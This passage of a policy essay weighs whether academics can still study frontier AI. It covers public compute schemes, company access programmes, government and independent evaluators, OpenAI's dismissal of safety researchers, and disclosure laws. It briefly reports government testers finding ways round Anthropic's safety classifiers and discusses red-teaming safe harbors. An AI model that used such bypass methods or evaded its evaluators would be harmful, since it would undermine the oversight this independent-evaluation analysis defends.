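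Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also claims that a leading company can improve its rivals' behaviour. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes his account of this "race to the top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

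Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause. According to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, the company warned in its new policy that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research".

The four reasons make a good case that somebody should study frontier models. They fit the evidence that the value of some methods appears only at large scale, and they explain why a university with small models can't do all of the work. They do not show that the people who study the models must also train and sell them. Anthropic accepted this in the same document, where it said it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its model's abilities and safety.

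Even if safety researchers need a developer of their own, it need not be in the lead. Calvin's list attributes the remark "you can't do safety from second place" to Anthropic. thezvi replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that Amodei admits this. Anthropic's 2023 statement also supports this view, because it warned against leaving careful researchers with systems "far behind the frontier", and a company in second place would not be far behind.

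Anthropic could answer that if every careful developer stopped, outside researchers would depend on the goodwill of less careful companies, which might refuse them access. That is a serious reason to want at least one careful company near the frontier while access remains voluntary, but it would be much weaker if the law gave independent researchers the kind of access that drug regulators have.

Building AI also has a downside that the benefits Anthropic claims must outweigh. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who says that a safety-minded company makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. In its statement, Anthropic recognises a related danger, that research motivated by safety could bring dangerous technology sooner.

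Whether a builder's warnings deserve extra trust depends partly on what the builder stands to gain, since a warning is more convincing when it costs the speaker money than when it brings in business. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts say the companies' calls for caution may strengthen their political influence and appeal to investors before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

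Albergotti looked at the same company a year earlier and concluded that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere. They may well be, but Goldman points out that interests can distort people's sincere opinions as well as lead them to lie. The builders' warnings have not always been taken seriously. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China.

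### Do academics still have influence?

Evidence that governments listen to academics or ignore them doesn't show whether academics are right, because people can have more or less influence than they deserve. Goldman similarly distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one.

Governments have continued to put academics in charge of major reviews of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of neural networks, chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a report on frontier AI policy after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. That report, published in June 2025, was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation.

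Such appointments probably reflect a wish for neutral chairs as much as a belief that professors know frontier models best. The people chosen are also far from typical, so their prominence is weak evidence of how much attention an ordinary academic receives. Bengio helped to create the methods behind today's models, and Li co-founded the AI company World Labs the year before the California report came out.

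Goldman explains that from 1923 to 1993, American courts decided whether to admit scientific testimony mainly by asking whether specialists in the field generally accepted the principle or method behind it. Since a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges have also considered other criteria, including whether the evidence has been peer reviewed and published. On those two criteria, an academic's published experiment would do better than a company's confidential one, even if the company had tested the model more thoroughly. But the rule covers only which evidence a jury may hear, not how much the jury should believe it.

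Companies have more direct ways to influence policy. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that, according to Calvin's list, would have replaced significant parts of state AI law. Companies can also influence which risks people discuss. In the Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times, Shoker said that talk of threats to humanity was drawing attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in weapons. Deciding which of these risks deserves more attention involves values as well as evidence, so knowing how to train a model doesn't give anyone a special right to decide.

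Some academics think universities should concentrate on judging instead of trying to compete at the frontier. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue that academic authority rests on shared practices such as peer review, open methods and organised doubt, and on independence from political and commercial power. They want universities to assess the quality of research, track where knowledge comes from, and act as a counterweight to private interests.

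They open by presenting the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry as an award for research done inside a company. That is only partly right, because the prize also recognised university research. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared it with David Baker of the University of Washington.

Their proposal would make good use of what academics still have, including independence, a wide range of specialists and a habit of publishing. Academics would still need access, because they can't trace where a model's knowledge came from if the developer won't reveal the training data.

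## Can public computing and access programmes close the gap?

Public computing programmes can supply enough machines for most academic AI projects, but they are far from closing the gap at the frontier. The main American and British schemes, plus New York's Empire AI and Europe's largest AI supercomputer, have in total less than 2 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Public computing programmes also address only the shortage of computing power. Researchers still need structured access from a closed model's owner to look inside it, and disclosure, either voluntary or required by law, to learn how it was made.

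### The main public schemes

| Scheme | Advanced chips | Reported use | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | 1,360 GPUs | About 900 teams and educators in two and a half years | 0.08% |
| Empire AI (New York) | 480 GPUs, worth about 770 H100s | More than 130 projects on its first machine, over 300 queued for its second | 0.04% |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | 6,472 GPUs | 414 university projects | 0.37% |
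| JUPITER (Germany) | About 24,000 GPUs | – | 1.4% |

The last column uses Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's compute in December 2025, equivalent to 1,743,000 H100s, and counts each American, British and German chip as one H100. For Empire AI, it follows the scheme's price list, which charges an hour on a newer GPU as two hours on an older one. Today's shares are probably lower, because OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending.

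The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) mostly shares machines that already exist. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it has since reached researchers in all 50 states. The GPU total comes from *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), which lists the federally funded machines on offer that January. The total leaves out about 900 older A100s, equivalent to roughly 300 H100s.

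If awards came at an even pace and each lasted the full 12 months allowed, about 360 teams would be active at once. Each would have just under four of the newer GPUs, about what a typical academic already had. In practice they have less, because the same machines also serve other scientists.

NAIRR's capacity has also been unstable. In 2024 CSET estimated the pilot's initial resources at about 5,000 H100-equivalents, but 87.5 per cent of that came from Summit, a supercomputer due to retire that October. CSET calculated that all the time then allotted to AI projects would provide at most 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with every chip running at full speed. That is half of what the Swiss team used to train Apertus.

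Some of the rest comes from donors. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park gave a million H100-hours, enough to run 114 of the chips continuously for a year. But by January 2026 the cloud services that NVIDIA, Amazon and Google had contributed were all paused.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. More of the money goes to a national portal, training and support than to chips. Anthropic spends $35 million on compute and infrastructure in about eight hours, at the rate Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A separate NSF programme has about $100 million for around ten state and regional AI hubs.

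Public machines do not automatically reach the researchers with the least computing power. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at America's most research-intensive universities made up about 71 per cent of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time. NAIRR is open to institutions of any size, but its organisers warn that applicants often fail to show experience of work at a similar scale, which is hard for a group that has never had a large cluster. NAIRR now offers small start-up awards, decided within two weeks, so that newcomers can run tests first.

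Empire AI is a $500 million consortium of nine New York institutions, funded by the state and private donors. Its first machine, Alpha, has 192 GPUs. The second, Beta, has 288 newer ones and cost $40 million, as UBNow reports in *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul called Beta the most powerful academic AI research computer in the country. Columbia University's *Empire AI* describes that as the aim for the next machine, Gamma, and Harvard's planned cluster of 1,144 GPUs also gives reason to doubt Hochul's claim. In November 2026, Hochul broke ground in Buffalo for Gamma's building, which should be ready in early 2028. The consortium's chair, Tom Secunda, said at the ceremony that state and private money was making up for a fall in other funding for academia, according to WXXI News' *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB’s North Campus* (2026).

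The UK has gone further. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) promised up to £2 billion for public compute until 2030 and a twentyfold expansion of AIRR. Expanding the two machines in the table twentyfold would give AIRR about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

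The largest item in the expansion is a £750 million supercomputer. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the UK's science and technology department, the first part should open in early 2028 and the full system, drawing 20 to 30 megawatts, in the financial year 2029–30. By comparison, OpenAI's chips were drawing 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025.

Consultants who evaluated AIRR for the government judged its start a success, and most users they surveyed said access had been worth the effort. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, adds that demand is beginning to strain its capacity as the government also gives time to start-ups. A second government-commissioned report forecasts that British demand for AI computing will rise about thirtyfold by 2031, faster than AIRR is due to grow. The forecast's absolute figures look wrong, because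 current demand of 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, as Salmon reports it, would occupy about four million H100s continuously, more than twice OpenAI's total.

The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, had chosen 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. These are supercomputing centres that offer machines, data and expert help to start-ups and smaller companies as well as universities. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is part of one and is by far the largest machine in the table. The European Commission also wants "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If one existed today, it would have about 6 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 computing power.

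### What a public allocation can train

A project never gets the whole machine. Columbia lets each approved project ask for the equivalent of 2,000 H100-hours on Empire AI to begin with, at a price of $1,000, of which the university pays half. In Britain UKRI's *Funding opportunity* offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months on AIRR's entry route, and OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) gives 150,000 hours for the largest route. At 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, those hours would supply:

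- Empire AI, first allocation: 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP
- AIRR, entry route: 1.4 × 10²² FLOP
- AIRR, largest route: 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The first amount of computing is enough to train a model of about five billion parameters under the Chinchilla rule, if nothing goes wrong. The last is about 70 per cent of what it took to train GPT-3 in 2020, and training Grok 4 took around 2,300 times this last amount.

Public machines are more useful for studying models that others have trained. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they need 671 gigabytes of memory, and eight H100s have 640. A research group therefore needs at least two eight-GPU machines just to load the model. Few groups own two, but every scheme in the table could lend them. Public compute can therefore give academics white-box access to open-weight models that most could not run on their own hardware.

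Much of the work on NAIRR is similarly modest. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes doctoral students at the University of Utah who are testing whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy. David Baker, a Nobel laureate who works on proteins, received 5,000 hours on a machine in Texas.

A government could also dedicate a national machine to work too large for any single allocation. Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 GPUs, could train a model the size of Apertus in a little over a month if it ran nothing else. It could train the two nearly identical models needed for a clean comparison in under three months, but other users would lose access for most of a term. Isambard-AI would still need more than seven years to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

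*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) summarises a workshop at which researchers gave practical reasons why many of them avoid national machines. AI conferences have frequent deadlines, and jobs in a shared queue may not finish in time. Applicants also have to predict what they will run, but exploratory work changes direction when experiments fail. Many groups prefer their own small clusters and rely on graduate students to repair them. NAIRR can take up to three months to decide on a full proposal and another one to three weeks to set up an account. *Position*, the ICML 2026 paper on compute inequality, argues that cheaper hardware and cloud credits will not solve the problem alone, and asks conferences to create benchmark tracks for research that uses little compute.

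### How companies admit researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer model services through NAIRR. Applicants must belong to an eligible organisation in the United States and submit a proposal of up to three pages. Independent reviewers assess it, and then a committee that includes a representative of every provider matches approved projects to resources. Researchers who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies, which might reassure someone planning to criticise one of them, but anyone who requests a company's model must let that company see the proposal.

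Researchers admitted to NAIRR must make their results openly available. They receive credits that make API access cheaper but don't let them see more of a model than other API users can. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run their own researcher programmes on this basis. Gil and Jha note that the models stay with the companies, which restricts the kinds of research that API access can support.

Joint projects, internships and part-time company jobs can give academics much more access. Some have used company clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs, along with private data and models, but they are often not allowed to publish what they find. Learning what is possible at that scale improves their judgement, but others have no way to check it.

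In all these arrangements, the company can end access by closing an account, withdrawing a model or stopping its donations of credits. It can also reduce what a researcher gets without ending access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it covertly limited Fable 5's help with AI research. For the most restricted models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, the company chooses the users.

### Government institutes and independent evaluators

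A few specialist testers have more access to frontier models than almost any university. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test new models under agreements with the developers. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given the two bodies versions of its systems ranging from fully protected to unprotected, documents on how the protections worked, and live scores from the classifiers that block harmful requests. The testers found ways round the protections, and the company redesigned part of them as a result. With only an ordinary account, the testers would have had to guess which layer of protection had blocked an attempt.

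Government institutes can get this access partly because a government can keep secrets and handle dangerous material, and partly because companies have reasons to stay on good terms with it. But the institutes' agreements with developers are voluntary, and the institutes do not try to answer every question. When the British institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. University researchers therefore cannot count on it to study, for example, whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice.

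METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has no government backing and depends more directly on the companies' goodwill. For METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training, though METR could not verify the answers itself. In exchange for this sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR published it. METR disclosed this condition so readers could take it into account.

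New York is trying to put an independent AI evaluator in a university. In January 2026, Governor Hochul's office announced a $30 million gift and $25 million of state university money for a centre at SUNY Binghamton to study the safety, security and transparency of AI (*Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*). The centre will bring together 80 experts and use Empire AI's machines to assess advanced systems independently, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026). Its interim directors are Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia. The centre will still need the developer's permission to test a closed model in ways that customers can't.

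### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how much evaluators also depend on the company's staff. On 9 October the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

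The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right, and both accounts may be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI holds most of the evidence an outsider would need to judge between the accounts: the messages, the policy and how it treated similar cases.

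Whoever is right, the company decides what its employees may tell an evaluator. Staff who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs may answer only the exact question asked. Evaluators often don't know which questions to ask, so a hint that one test gave odd results can be more useful than another week of testing the model.

Consent can still support independent judgement, but mainly when the findings are unfavourable. If METR reports a dangerous ability in a model whose owner could have refused it access, readers have little reason to suspect it of flattery. A clean report is weaker evidence. In the earlier example, silence from an academic with better access, who found 80 per cent of flaws and published them all, lowered the listener's suspicion from 50 to 17 per cent. If the company could block half of that academic's critical reports, false alarms included, silence would be much less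 reassuring:

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.975) ≈ 38 per cent

That is almost the same as the 39 per cent for an academic with ordinary access who was free to publish, so a veto over half the critical findings would cancel almost all the benefit of deeper access. The figures are invented, and nobody has shown that OpenAI blocked any of METR's findings. But an evaluator's right to publish can matter as much as its level of access.

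### What the law protects

Independent testers also face the risk of losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, whatever compute they have. Companies' terms of use often forbid the kind of probing that reveals a fault, such as trying to get past a safety filter. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, ask companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for safety research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly. They also suggest letting universities or another trusted organisation help decide who qualifies, to stop companies from favouring friendly researchers.

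This would protect people who already do useful work with black-box access, and it would place little burden on companies. But a company could withdraw a voluntary promise just when a finding was damaging. A law would be more secure, but legislators would have to define good faith tightly enough that a criminal could not claim to be doing research. Neither a promise nor a law would give anyone access to a model's parameters.

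Employees need a different protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars large developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The Act does not list outside evaluators among these recipients, so a researcher who tells METR about a problem cannot rely on this provision as one who tells the attorney general can. Adding approved evaluators would be a small change, and the OpenAI dispute is an argument for making it.

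### What developers now have to disclose

California's act also requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would include Grok 4 but not Apertus.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers to register with the state, publish their safety frameworks, supply transparency reports and disclose critical incidents within 72 hours. A new state office for digital governance will oversee them, according to Governor Hochul's office in *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. These duties will give academics more documents to study and a way to catch a company that breaks its own published policy. But a safety framework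 describes how a company intends to behave, and outsiders can't check the tests behind a company's report from the report alone.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators deeper access. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation, which regulators can demand to see. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carry "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If the documents are not enough, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access through an API or to the source code. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

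This brings Europe's regulator closer to the position of a drug agency, but it does less for universities. A professor may take part as an appointed expert, but has no right to examine a model that the Commission has not chosen to investigate. The published summary describes the main sources of the training data without listing every text, so a researcher usually still cannot tell whether the data contained a particular test question.

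Another European law, the Digital Services Act, obliges the largest online platforms to provide data to approved researchers who study the risks these services create for society. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, declare their funding and keep the data secure. A regulator, rather than the platform, approves them. Under voluntary programmes, the developer of a frontier model decides who gets access, and a similar rule would give that decision to a public body.

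### Objections: cost, security and trade secrets

Even a rich company may object to the cost. One per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would give outside researchers about 17,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 13 times NAIRR's newer GPUs. One per cent of $50 billion a year is $500 million, as much as Empire AI's whole budget. But testing a finished model takes far less than this, and the time of the engineers needed to support the testers is probably scarcer. A law could reasonably require access for a limited number of approved projects and let the company recover some of the expense.

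Consultants working for the British government estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public money spent on AI compute, but such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about future inventions. The UK does not expect to match the companies. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) describes a British grant to university laboratories as an alternative to competing with big technology firms on cash and compute.

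Security is a more serious objection, and a good reason not to send a frontier model's parameters to a campus. A stolen copy cannot be recalled, and a version without safeguards could help its user attack computer networks. Universities are open, with many visitors and short-term staff, and their machines are not built to keep data secret. Empire AI is not yet certified to hold even sensitive medical data, though it hopes to have part of its system certified by early 2027.

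Security is a weaker reason to refuse structured access than to withhold the parameters themselves, because under structured access the parameters stay on the company's servers. The company can log every request and limit how much information leaves. There is still some risk, because a researcher with deep access might learn how to defeat the safeguards and describe the method carelessly. Anthropic's work with the British and American institutes suggests that vetted outsiders can handle sensitive material, but those testers work in government, and a university would have to meet comparable standards.

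Trade secrets are harder to protect by technical means, because the facts academics most want, such as what the training data contains and which methods worked, are often the ones a competitor would pay for. Companies reasonably argue that full publication would help rivals who disclose nothing. IBM's high transparency score shows that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable model.

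One answer is to share more sensitive information with fewer people. The EU already does this by publishing the data summary and keeping the technical documentation confidential. A regulator could go further and let approved academics query the confidential material without copying it. They might, for instance, check whether a given test was in the training data and publish only the answer. Outsiders could then find out whether a model's high score was meaningful, while the training methods stayed secret.
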